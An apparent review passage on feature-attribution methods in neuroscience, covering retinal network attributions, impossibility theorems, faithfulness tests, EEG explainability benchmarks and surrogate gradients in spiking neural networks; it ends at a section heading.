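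Comparisons between coordinate systems need more care. In a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor, deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting the top 3% of time points changed it by only 10. The two deletions are not equally severe, however, because a few frequencies can carry most of a rhythmic signal, while 3% of its time points cannot. Kechris and colleagues warn that badly chosen coordinates produce clean-looking but misleading maps.

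### From 10,368 units to three pathways

Researchers can also divide an output among the units inside a network. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) did this with a three-layer network fitted to the responses of salamander ganglion cells to natural scenes. The network reproduces several known responses to artificial stimuli that it was not trained on.

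One of these is the omitted stimulus response. A ganglion cell responds weakly to each flash in a regular series, then fires a large burst when a flash is missing. The burst comes at a constant delay after the missing flash was due, so its timing depends on the rhythm of the series. One existing theory relied on oscillations in bipolar cells that adapt to the rhythm, but recordings had not found such adaptation. Another combined an ON and an OFF pathway, and correctly predicted how the start of the burst shifts but not how its peak does.

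The network's first layer has eight types of unit, or channels, each repeated at 36 × 36 positions, for a total of 10,368 units. Tanaka and colleagues raised the stimulus gradually from a baseline of a zero-contrast screen to full contrast, and averaged the gradient of the ganglion cell's response with respect to each unit along the way. They call this average the unit's effective weight. A unit's attribution is its effective weight times its filtered input, and the 10,368 attributions add up to the predicted firing rate.

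They then used the symmetry of the stimulus to reduce the number of attributions. The flashes fill the whole screen, so every unit in a channel receives the same input. Summing over positions leaves eight attributions at each moment, one per channel, and these still add up to the full response. A moving bar is uniform in only one direction, so summing along that direction leaves 8 × 36 = 288 attributions.

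Finally, they kept the channels with large attributions and built a smaller model from them. Three channels were enough to reproduce the omitted stimulus response. An OFF channel produced most of the small responses to the flashes, and two ON channels produced the burst. One of the ON channels has a filter with an early peak and a long tail, so it adds up several flashes and contributes more when they are close together. The other has a late peak and a short tail and responds only to the last flash. As the flashes get further apart, the channel with the early peak contributes less and the peak of the burst moves later.

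A grey baseline works well for finding the channels behind the burst, but less well for finding the moment in the stimulus that triggered it. If the screen is at the baseline grey when a flash goes missing, that moment gets zero attribution, like the black pixel above. In a supplementary analysis, Tanaka and colleagues instead used an uninterrupted series of flashes as the baseline, and the attribution concentrated on the first missing flash.

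The three-pathway account was a new hypothesis. For three other phenomena, the reduced models agreed with mechanisms that physiologists had already proposed:

- In latency coding, where stronger flashes evoke earlier responses, slow inhibition from an ON channel cuts short fast excitation from an OFF channel.
- In motion anticipation, where the response to a moving bar runs ahead of it, inhibition trims the trailing edge of the activity.
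- In motion reversal, where cells fire a burst after a bar turns back, inhibition truncates late responses and so keeps the delay constant.

These matches are evidence that the network learned something like the retina's own solutions, but they are matches with theories, not all of which were settled.

### Comparing the hidden units with real cells

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*. They used recordings from 43 interneurons in other retinas, a mixture of bipolar cells and mostly inhibitory amacrine cells. They showed the network the same flickering checkerboards used in the recordings and found the best match for each cell among the network's 16 types of hidden unit. Although the network had been trained only on ganglion cells, the best-matching units correlated with the interneurons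 about as well as the most similar interneurons correlated with each other.

That is a strong result for a hidden layer, but it only partly supports the account of the burst. Most of the recorded cells were OFF cells, whereas the burst depends on an ON pathway. In addition, a high correlation means that a unit and a cell respond alike, but they could still affect the ganglion cell differently.

Some details of the explanations also changed. In the 2023 version, the omitted stimulus response comes from two OFF channels and one ON channel with a biphasic filter, which has a positive and a negative phase. A small network of only these three channels reproduced the main features of the response. Latency coding now involved excitation and inhibition within both the ON and the OFF pathways. This fits an older experiment better than the 2019 account does, because the OFF pathway in that experiment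 still showed latency coding when a drug blocked the ON pathway.

So the burst still depended on the same number of pathways, but not on the same ones. An attribution describes one fitted network, and another network that predicts equally well may divide the computation differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for input features. When features are strongly correlated and equally good models rank them in opposite orders, no ranking can at once agree with every model, stay the same across models and order every pair of features.

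The evidence behind Virgili and Marre's example of a wrong mechanism came from an experiment on living tissue, which raised a more serious problem. In *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024) recorded from mouse ganglion cells during series of 12 dark flashes, at 6 to 16 flashes per second. In the 12 cells they analysed, each extra millisecond between flashes delayed the burst by 1.13 milliseconds on average. They then applied strychnine, which blocks the amacrine cells that use glycine as their transmitter. The burst remained, but the delay per extra millisecond fell to 0.07 milliseconds.

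Ebert and colleagues explain this with an inhibitory synapse that weakens with use. Rapid flashes weaken it more, leaving less inhibition to hold back the burst. In their circuit model, the delay per extra millisecond was 1.13 and dropped to 0.31 when they fixed the synapse's strength. The model also predicted that the timing would be less accurate after 5 flashes than after 12, and new recordings confirmed this, with values of 0.69 and 0.84. They could not stop the weakening in real tissue without changing the inhibition itself, so that part of the explanation rests on the model. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a review of amacrine cells, notes that the cells in this circuit are still unidentified.

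Ebert and colleagues say their findings don't fit the purely excitatory timing mechanism that Tanaka's group proposed. They suspect that the network's channels mix the properties of bipolar and amacrine cells. The network was fitted to salamanders, which may use a different mechanism from mice, so the experiment does not settle the matter for them. It does show a limit that applies to any attribution method used on this network. The network's connections have fixed strengths, so no method could have assigned any part of the burst to a synapse that weakens.

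### An impossibility theorem

Attributions are not, in general, a reliable way to predict what would happen if an input changed, though people often use them for this. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a positive score does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, and that a score of zero does not guarantee that changing the feature would have no effect.

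Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. The theorem also requires a class of models that can behave in any chosen way near the input and be piecewise linear elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. The baseline must also include values outside this neighbourhood of the input, as a black image or a training set normally does.

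The theorem applies to any rule that uses only the attribution to tell apart two ways the model might behave near the input, such as rising or falling as a feature increases. The rule's worst-case sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip.

Two models with a single input x show why. Let f(x) = x/2 and g(x) = min(x, 3 − x), and compare x = 2 with a baseline of 0. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both models. Yet raising x to 2.1 raises the first output to 1.05 and lowers the second to 0.9. The general proof similarly changes the model far from the input to give the attribution any desired value, while leaving the model's behaviour near the input unchanged. The gradients at x = 2 do distinguish the two models, since they are 0.5 for f and −1 for g, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable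 for small enough changes.

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether trained networks are better behaved, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better. On images, every method was near chance. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they don't directly cover the larger regions that people usually look at in a heat map.

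Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the task exactly and then querying the model on changed inputs. Suppose ten pixels might contain a watermark, and the user wants to know whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 evaluations detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features. Methods that search for the most influential masks need less computation, but Bilodeau and colleagues found no proof of when they are reliable.

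In the retinal studies, the attributions of the hidden units still add up to the predicted firing rate, despite the theorem. But the theorem does mean that a channel's positive attribution does not prove that slightly more activity in that channel would make the ganglion cell fire more. As the product x₁ × x₂ shows, an attribution is also not the amount of firing that would be lost if the channel fell silent. Measuring that loss requires running the network without the channel.

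## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

One way to check an attribution is to run the network without one of its channels. Most checks are indirect, because nobody has the correct explanation of a trained network to compare the attribution with. Researchers scramble what the network has learned and see whether the explanation changes, delete the highest-scoring features, retrain the network without those features, or plant a signal whose position they know. Any of these tests can give the wrong result, either passing a bad explanation or failing a good one.

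### Randomizing the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a trained network's saliency map should change when the network's weights change. The gradient of a linear model, for example, is its weights, so new weights give a new map. In their weight test, they replace the weights with random ones, either throughout the network, layer by layer, or in a single layer while the rest stay intact. In their label test, they train another network of the same design on the same data with shuffled labels, and its map should differ from the original's. Guided backpropagation fails both tests, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

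A saliency map that stays the same whatever the network has learned cannot help anyone find a fault in the network. Testing whether the map changes when the weights change can show that it depends on them, but not that it depends on them correctly. A method that reversed the sign of every gradient would also pass this test.

A faithful method can also fail a test that changes the model's weights. Suppose a linear model has the inputs 10, 10, 0 and 0 and the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. Gradient times input gives the scores 10, −10, 0 and 0. If the weights change to 1, 1, −1 and −1, the scores become 10, 10, 0 and 0. Both sets of scores are correct, and the correlation between them is 0. But if the heat map drops the signs, as many do, the two maps are identical and the method's output seems not to depend on the weights.

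With images, the result of a faithfulness test depends partly on how one compares the saliency maps. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), the outline of a handwritten 3 remained visible in a gradient times input map of a network trained on random labels. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), by contrast, the rank correlation between integrated gradients maps fell close to zero once the last layer had random weights.

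Whether a method passes such a test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did plain gradients, because its maps picked out the relevant object and differed from those of a random network. When a picture has a single object, a method that only traces edges can look right whatever the network's weights are.

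### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test removes features from highest score to lowest and records the output after each removal. If f = 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ and all inputs are 1, the output is 9. Removing the inputs from largest contribution to smallest, by setting each to 0, leaves 4, then 1, then 0, an average of 1.7. The reverse order leaves 8, 5 and 0, an average of 4.3. A lower average means a better ranking. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the features back in the same order, and a good ranking restores the output quickly.

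An explanation scores well on both tests by ranking inputs by their contribution to the output rather than by the output's sensitivity to them. If x₁ is only 0.1, it still has the largest gradient, but removing it now lowers the output by 0.5, less than removing either of the other inputs would. A saliency map can therefore score badly on deletion even when its gradients are correct.

The main objection to deletion is that it creates inputs unlike any the model was trained on. The output may fall because a grey hole in a photograph is unfamiliar to the network, even if the hole covers nothing important. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be in EEG foundation models, large networks that learn from many unlabelled recordings before being adapted to a task. They dropped each electrode's channel with a probability of one half. Setting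 the dropped channels to zero lowered the accuracy of one model, BrainOmni, by an average of 12.8 percentage points, while leaving them out of the input lowered it by only 2.4. The same information was missing both times, so most of the drop came from the way the network handled the zeros.

One reply is to use only the kinds of deletion that the model was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on changes of that kind. In Širca's comparison, REVE lost the least when channels were zeroed, and it had already been trained with hidden channels. This answers the objection, but only for networks trained this way, and many were not.

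Other researchers make the deletions milder by zeroing only short stretches of the signal or filling the gap with noise that has the same mean and variance. They also compare the result with random deletions, which should hurt the model just as much if the harm comes only from the input being unfamiliar. This comparison helps but isn't conclusive, because removing one compact block may produce a stranger input than removing scattered points.

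Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough test, remove and retrain (ROAR), in 2019. It deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new network on what is left, and measures that network's accuracy. Because the new network is trained with those features missing, a drop in accuracy suggests that they held information the remaining features did not provide.

ROAR deletes the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and retrains, so it tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the original network uses only x₁. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to x₁. After x₁ is deleted, the retrained network uses x₂ and is just as accurate, so ROAR gives the faithful attribution a poor score. ROAR therefore measures what the data contain more than what the model uses. This matters a good deal for EEG,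 where neighbouring electrodes pick up overlapping signals. The pattern of deleted inputs can also reveal the class if it differs from class to class.

Deletion and insertion scores lose some of their value once a method optimizes them. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the small set of image regions that best preserves a model's answer when everything else is hidden. Finding this set is useful, but a high insertion score then mostly confirms that the search worked.

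### Planting a known answer

Researchers can plant the informative signal in the data themselves and check whether the map highlights it. Of the four tests, only this one can show that a map is right and not merely responsive. The test assumes that the network uses the whole planted signal. If a pulse lasts 100 milliseconds and the network uses only the first 20, a faithful map covers a fifth of the pulse and may look incomplete. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) partly avoids this problem by controlling the model as well as the data. Its networks have a backdoor, meaning that they have been trained to give a particular output whenever a trigger pattern appears.

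EEG decoders are good candidates for this test. Anyone can see whether a heat map highlights the dog in a photograph, but few people can look at 60 voltage traces and say which moments matter. In real recordings, nobody knows exactly when or where the informative signal occurs, and it varies from trial to trial. But physicists understand well how a current in the brain spreads to the scalp, so a simulation can put a signal in a chosen place and compute what each electrode would record.

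### Twelve methods on simulated EEG

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, ran such a simulation. They placed signals in a detailed model of the head, computed the voltages at 62 electrodes for one second, and added noise. There were three tasks:

- **Timing:** four classes of brief voltage deflection, which differed in when they occurred, in sign or in source, with 10,000 examples of each.
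- **Frequency:** bursts of activity in one of four bands between 3 and 58 Hz.
- **Location:** the same kinds of signal, coming from either the left or the right hemisphere.

A network with six convolutional layers learned each task separately. The noise was always stronger than the signal, with signal-to-noise ratios from −3.5 to −23 decibels. At the lowest noise level, the network was right at least 98% of the time. At the highest, its accuracy was 74% on timing and 42% on frequency (chance is 25%), and 72% on location (chance is 50%).

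For timing and frequency, the researchers measured a method's accuracy as the share of its total score that fell inside the planted signal. For location, they compared the whole pattern across the scalp with the true one, because a source in the brain reaches every electrode to some extent. They then randomized the weights and, separately, the labels, and measured how similar the maps remained. The table summarizes the results for seven of the methods.

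| Method | Timing | Frequency | Location | Map changes after randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Best | Best | Good | Yes |
| LRP, gradient times input | Close behind | Close behind | Good | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Poor | Best, unless noise is strong | Yes |
| Saliency map | Good | Good | Good | No |
| Guided backpropagation | Good | Good | Poor | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | Worst | Poor | Good | No |

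Deconvolution, FullGrad, ScoreCAM and LayerCAM also gave maps that changed too little, while Guided Grad-CAM had mixed results. The failure of saliency maps matters most in practice, because saliency maps were the most common method in the 33 EEG studies with explanations that Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal found in a literature search.

Grad-CAM does poorly on timing and frequency because late layers are as coarse in time as in space. Many EEG networks also combine signals from different electrodes in an early layer, so a late-layer Grad-CAM map cannot distinguish individual electrodes.

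The saliency maps found the planted signal fairly well, yet looked much the same when the network had learned nothing useful. Some of their accuracy may therefore come from the network's architecture or from how much the signal stands out, which is a reason not to rely on planted signals alone. Plain gradients had passed the image tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so results on photographs are a poor guide to how a method behaves on EEG.

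### Tests on real recordings

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, tested seven methods on data from three experiments. Participants imagined moving parts of their body, watched a spelling program make mistakes, or grew drowsy in a driving simulator. The team trained two convolutional networks on each dataset: EEGNet, a small network popular in EEG research, and a seven-layer network called InterpretableCNN. They applied the methods to 900 to 1,100 trials per dataset and used maps of random numbers for comparison.

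Without a planted answer to check against, they used deletion and a related perturbation test. In the perturbation test, they set a short stretch of one channel, at most 2.3% of the trial, to zero and measured how much the output changed. After doing this 100 times, they correlated the output changes with the attributions of the zeroed stretches.

Median correlations were between 0.4 and 1 for gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT. They were mostly around 0, no better than for random maps, for saliency maps, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. The deletion test divided the methods the same way. With the better methods, removing less than a tenth of the data lowered the probability of the predicted class to below 0.2.

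Cui and colleagues explain the split with a linear model, in which the better methods give the contribution that a deletion removes, while a saliency map gives only the weight. Their saliency maps also used absolute values, so they couldn't show whether the output would rise or fall. The result is good evidence that saliency maps don't predict the effects of deletion, but not that they get the gradient wrong.

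Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025) seem to reach a different verdict in *What does my network learn?*, with Grad-CAM ranked highest. They trained EEGNet and ResNet18, a deeper network designed for images, to tell from EEG which of three pictures a person was seeing (26 people) and whether a stretch of EEG came before or after a sound (20 people). On the picture task, the networks were right 52% and 53% of the time, against a chance level of 33%. The researchers then gave each map an "interpretability score", the highest correlation over time between the map and the strength of the EEG response.

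| Dataset and network | Saliency map | Grad-CAM, first layer | Grad-CAM, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, EEGNet | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Pictures, ResNet18 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Sounds, EEGNet | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Sounds, ResNet18 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

This score measures how closely an explanation resembles the data, not how faithful it is to the network. Someone could get a perfect 1 by copying the strength of the recording without using the network. First-layer Grad-CAM has an advantage because activity in that layer is still close to the input, and Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues say its high scores are partly to be expected. They also say a low score doesn't prove that a network learned something irrelevant.

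One of their observations does bear on faithfulness. For EEG recorded before the sound, the saliency maps showed much the same pattern as for EEG recorded after it, while the Grad-CAM maps were faint and diffuse. This fits the finding from the simulation that saliency maps differ too little between classes.

### Where the three studies disagree

The same methods did best in the simulation and on Cui's recordings, which is encouraging because the data, networks and tests all differed. However, the success of LRP and gradient times input counts as roughly one result. The two methods give identical maps in InterpretableCNN, whose only nonlinear units replace negative sums with zero, and their maps were nearly identical in the simulation.

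The studies disagree about saliency maps mainly because they scored them differently. The maps did well when scored on overlap with the planted signal and badly when scored on whether they predicted the effect of a deletion. For Grad-CAM, the studies differed in both the score and the layer. The simulation tested the last convolutional layer, where timing is blurred, while the highest scores in the 2025 study came from the first layer of EEGNet.

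The maps also depend on the network. EEGNet and ResNet18 were about equally accurate on the pictures, but EEGNet's maps emphasized electrodes at the back of the head, over the visual cortex, while ResNet18's also drew on frontal or central ones. Both maps may still be faithful, since the networks may have solved the task differently. Cui's team ran two tests on every combination of three datasets and two networks. The quality of the maps varied with both the dataset and the network, but mostly the same methods did better, so the score is the more likely reason for the disagreement over saliency maps.

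### One trial or the average

A method that does well on average can still fail on a particular trial. In Cui's imagined-movement data, with the longest deletions, the correlations for the better methods ranged from about 0.6 to 1 for EEGNet and from 0.2 to 0.8 for InterpretableCNN. In the drowsiness data, they stayed between 0.8 and 1. In one trial, the map for InterpretableCNN marked electrode CP3 as the main reason for a wrong answer, but deleting that electrode raised the probability of that answer from 0.6 to 0.98. EEGNet's map for the same trial looked similar but passed its tests. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend testing each map separately and printing the results beside it.

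Most published EEG maps are averages. Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues, for example, averaged over correctly classified trials, then participants, then repeated rounds of training. Averaged maps look more reliable than individual ones. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression, found that attributions were much more consistent after averaging across people than in single segments.

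Averaging removes noise, but it can also remove real effects. If an electrode scores +1 in half the trials and −1 in the other half, its average is 0 even though every decision depended on it. Signs do flip in practice. Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, trained a foundation model five times per task and setup and sometimes found nearly the same map with all the colours reversed. An average map can describe what a network tends to rely on across a group, but a doctor who wants to know why the network flagged one patient needs a map that has passed a test on that patient's recording.

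### DeepLIFT's reputation and the newer models

Later researchers have used the early benchmarks to choose a method. Fraternali, Magosso and Borra (2026), in *Inferring Arm Movement Direction from EEG Signals Using Explainable Deep Learning*, chose DeepLIFT because it had been the most effective method for EEG in "a recent benchmark". They applied it to EEGNet, which predicted the direction of a reaching movement, and concluded that the network relied mostly on the preparation period before the arm moved.

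Using DeepLIFT on EEGNet is defensible, since Cui's team had also tested that combination with real recordings. But DeepLIFT beat LRP and gradient times input only narrowly in the simulation, and Grad-CAM was better at location when the noise was moderate. The evidence suggests that DeepLIFT is a reasonable default for convolutional EEG networks, but its maps still need checking. Fraternali and colleagues ran such a check by replacing parts of the recording with zeros. With three directions to choose from, blanking out the preparation period lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, while blanking out the movement lowered it by 6. Zeros are an unfamiliar input here too, but both periods lasted two seconds, so the comparison is fairly even.

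The step from convolutional networks to foundation models is larger. Most foundation models are transformers, which combine information through attention, and Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal's simulation included none. Širca's and Meyer zu Bexten's teams still cite it to support using LRP on transformers, though Meyer zu Bexten's team acknowledges the gap and adds its own test. That team trained a model to detect heartbeats from EEG. This is an easy test, but its answer is known without simulated data because the heart's electrical field is strongest at the electrodes nearest to it. The relevance was concentrated at the electrode closest to the heart, low on the back of the head.

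*EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) compared six methods, not including DeepLIFT, on five foundation models. It masked one channel at a time and correlated the drop in the output with each method's ranking of the channels. No method was best in every case. On recordings that doctors had classed as normal or abnormal, the correlation for integrated gradients was 0.98 for one model's "abnormal" class and 0.09 for another's. Correlations for occlusion, which itself works by masking, ranged from −0.41 to 0.99.

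These scores may be unreliable. Those for the normal and abnormal recordings appear to come from one person per class. The lowest scores belong to a model called BIOT, which learned almost none of the tasks that Širca's team gave it. Ma and Wang suspect that weak performance explains some of the low scores. For timing, three of the models divide the recording into only five segments. SHAP ranked the segments perfectly for one model, but a random ranking would do so once in 120 tries.

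*EEG-PRISM* (Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman, 2026) applied the planted-answer test to foundation models, using simulated EEG with a known frequency and a known source in the brain. It converted the attributions from electrodes and time points into frequencies and brain locations. Across five models and four explanation methods, it recovered the frequency almost perfectly and the location with 69.2% accuracy. In real epilepsy recordings, it found the region where the seizure began with 50% accuracy. Location is harder partly because there are more possible sources than electrodes, so many arrangements of sources produce the same voltages on the scalp. A wrong location may therefore come from an error in the explanation, the network or the source estimate, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

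## Explaining networks of spiking neurons

The EEG networks in these tests pass graded numbers from unit to unit, whereas most neurons in the brain send brief, all-or-none pulses called spikes. Spiking neural networks copy this feature. Engineers like them because chips built for spikes can save a lot of energy. But many of the explanation methods described so far need a gradient, and an output that can only be 0 or 1 doesn't have a useful one. Researchers either replace the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve or score inputs without gradients.

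### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The most common unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps a running total called the membrane potential, after the voltage across a real neuron's membrane. At each time step, part of the potential leaks away and the incoming spikes add their weights to the rest. If the potential exceeds a threshold, the neuron fires, and its potential then drops by the size of the threshold. Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*, write the update as

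u[t] = λ × u[t−1] + Σⱼ wⱼ × sⱼ[t] − θ × s[t−1]

Here u is the potential, λ is the fraction of it that carries over from one step to the next, and θ is the threshold. Input j has weight wⱼ, and sⱼ[t] is 1 if that input spikes at step t and 0 otherwise. The last term applies only if the neuron fired at the previous step.

The leak makes the timing of spikes matter as well as their number. Suppose λ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and every input spike has a weight of 0.6. Three spikes in a row raise the potential to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, and the neuron fires. If the three spikes arrive at every other step instead, the potential peaks at 0.6, 0.75 and 0.79, and the neuron does not fire.

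The neuron's output is 1 if its potential u is greater than the threshold θ and 0 otherwise. If θ is 1, raising the potential from 0.90 to 0.91 leaves the output at 0, and raising it from 1.20 to 1.21 leaves it at 1. The derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the output jumps and the derivative doesn't exist. The chain rule multiplies the gradient for every input by this derivative, so the correct saliency map of a spiking network is blank almost everywhere and, as with a saturated output, useless.

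### Surrogate gradients

Training has the same problem, because a gradient of zero doesn't indicate how to adjust the weights. The usual solution is a surrogate gradient. The network keeps its hard threshold when it computes an output, but the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Kim and Panda use a triangle, 0.3 × max(0, 1 − |u − θ|/θ), which peaks at the threshold and falls to zero at u = 0 and u = 2θ.

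A map made with a surrogate gradient describes this smooth substitute, not the step function that the network uses. The difference can be seen in a single neuron with a threshold of 1 that receives one, two or three spikes at once, each with a weight of 0.6.

| Input spikes | Potential | Fires? | Fires with one spike fewer? | True gradient | Surrogate gradient for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
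| 1 | 0.6 | No | No | 0 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 1.2 | Yes | No | 0 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 1.8 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.036 |

With two spikes, the neuron needs both to fire. With three, no single spike is necessary, yet the surrogate still credits each one. This is defensible, since removing any two would stop the neuron from firing, and SHAP would give each spike a third of the credit. But the triangle's shape determines the amount, so a lone spike that fails to make the neuron fire gets three times as much credit as each of three spikes that succeed.

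Different surrogate curves assign different amounts of credit. One popular surrogate is 1/(1 + k|u − θ|)², where a larger k makes the curve steeper. Raising k from 1 to 100 shrinks the credit for each of the three spikes by a factor of about 2,000, although the neuron, its inputs and its output do not change.

Integrated gradients also lose completeness when they are computed with surrogates. Suppose the two inputs rise together from 0 to full strength, which takes the potential from 0 to 1.2 and the output from 0 to 1. The attributions should add up to 1, the change in output, but they add up to the area under the surrogate curve between 0 and 1.2, which is 0.68 for a triangle of height 1 and 0.20 for Kim and Panda's surrogate.

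Surrogate gradients have a theoretical basis in one setting, networks whose neurons fire at random with a probability that rises smoothly with the potential. For such neurons, Gygax and Zenke (2024) found in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* that the surrogate derivative matches the derivative of this probability curve, known as escape noise. Suppose a noisy neuron fires with a probability of 2% at a potential of 0.6, 88% at 1.2 and almost 100% at 1.8. The third spike now makes a difference, because it raises the chance of firing by about 12 percentage points. A surrogate map may therefore describe a noisy network fairly well but give a poor description of the same network without noise, and most of the networks that people explain are noise-free.

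### Bias in the gradients

In *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues (2025) found that the gap changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. A change in size alone could be harmless, since it would only make a map brighter or fainter. They computed the weight gradients of a network with four layers of 64 neurons, using surrogates of different steepness. A very steep surrogate, with k = 100, served as a stand-in for the true gradient. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. In deep layers, the similarity for shallow surrogates fell to 0, which made the weight updates there "essentially random".

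A steep surrogate is not an easy fix, because it is nonzero only for neurons very close to their threshold, so little of the gradient remains after several layers. Success in training also doesn't show that a surrogate is suitable for explanation. When Van den Berghe and colleagues trained networks by trial and error, shallow or gradually steepening surrogates roughly doubled performance, which they attributed to the noise helping the network explore. The same noise would make a heat map less reliable. They measured gradients with respect to weights, not inputs, but a saliency map also requires passing the gradient back through every layer, so it probably has the same problem.

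Grad-CAM also needs gradients, but only as far back as the layer it explains. Kim and Panda adapted it to spiking networks and got flat, washed-out maps, an effect they call "heatmap smoothing" and attribute to errors that build up from layer to layer. In *A Closer Look at Knowledge Distillation in Spiking Neural Network Training*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a spiking network to imitate an ordinary one by matching the two networks' heat maps. They judged Grad-CAM too inaccurate for the spiking network because of the surrogate gradient, so they added up the spikes at each position instead.

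The evidence on Grad-CAM is weaker than that on weight gradients. Kim and Panda measured how much the brightness of a map varies from pixel to pixel, and Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with example maps. Deletion tests are more informative, because a map can have plenty of contrast and still be wrong, and a faithful map of a network that uses the whole picture would be flat.

### Gradient maps for spikes and pixels

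Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023), in *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks*, ran such tests on four methods that all use surrogate gradients. Two are saliency maps. The score for a class is the number of spikes from its output neuron, and the gradient of that score gives a value for every pixel at every time step. These values form a three-dimensional block and estimate how the score would change if a spike appeared or disappeared at each point. For a still image, Bitar and colleagues sum the values over time to get one number per pixel.

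The other two methods adapt integrated gradients. For a still image, the method brightens a black baseline step by step and converts each intermediate image into spikes before computing its gradient. Recordings from an event camera, a sensor that emits a spike when a pixel's brightness changes, are harder to handle because a spike is either present or absent and can't be scaled gradually. Bitar and colleagues start from an empty recording and add time steps from the real one until it is complete. Every point on the path is then a valid spike recording, although the gradients are still surrogates.

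They tested the methods on two convolutional networks. One classified small greyscale photographs with 63% accuracy, and the other recognised hand gestures from an event camera with 81% accuracy. Integrated gradients did very well on the gestures. Deleting the top-ranked 5% of possible spike positions destroyed the network's answer, and inserting only those positions into an empty recording restored it. On 600 photographs that the network had originally classified correctly, inserting about 5% of the spikes brought accuracy to around 50%.

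When the test deleted or inserted whole pixels, integrated gradients beat the other methods designed for spiking networks but not LIME or RISE. These two treat the network as a black box and measure how its output responds to many altered images. They are slow, however:

| Method | Average time per image |
|---|---|
| Surrogate saliency map | 0.03 seconds |
| Surrogate integrated gradients | 1.5 seconds |
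| Spike Activation Map | 8.4 seconds |
| RISE | 13.3 seconds |
| LIME | 49.8 seconds |

So despite their bias, surrogate gradients carry information about which inputs matter, but their signs look less reliable. When Bitar and colleagues ranked features by absolute value, integrated gradients did better in all the tests. If the signs were right, this ranking should do worse, because it deletes features that count against the class along with those that support it.

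The maps also depended on how the researchers turned pixels into spikes. In time-to-first-spike coding, each pixel sends one spike after a delay of 0 to 255 steps, set by its brightness. In Poisson coding, each pixel sends spikes at random, at a rate that depends on its brightness. Burst coding and phase coding also use several spikes per pixel. With the same photographs and attribution method, the four codes gave very different maps. Time-to-first-spike coding produced distinct clusters, and phase coding highlighted similar features but with more noise. The maps for Poisson and burst coding hardly seemed to focus on the object.

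Bitar and colleagues conclude that the code affects which features matter most, which is plausible because a network can only use what the code makes easy to read. But they compared the maps by eye, and the networks' accuracy also varied with the code. Some of the difference could come from the last step of the method rather than from the network, since adding up scores over time may suit a code with one spike per pixel better than a code with many. Either way, a map of a photograph seen by a spiking network should be labeled with the code used, just as an attribution should be with its baseline.

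The spikes in a baseline depend on how the input is encoded. With time-to-first-spike coding, a black pixel fires at the earliest possible moment, so every pixel in a black baseline image spikes simultaneously. For the event camera, where a spike means that something moved, the baseline has no spikes.

### Scores from spike times

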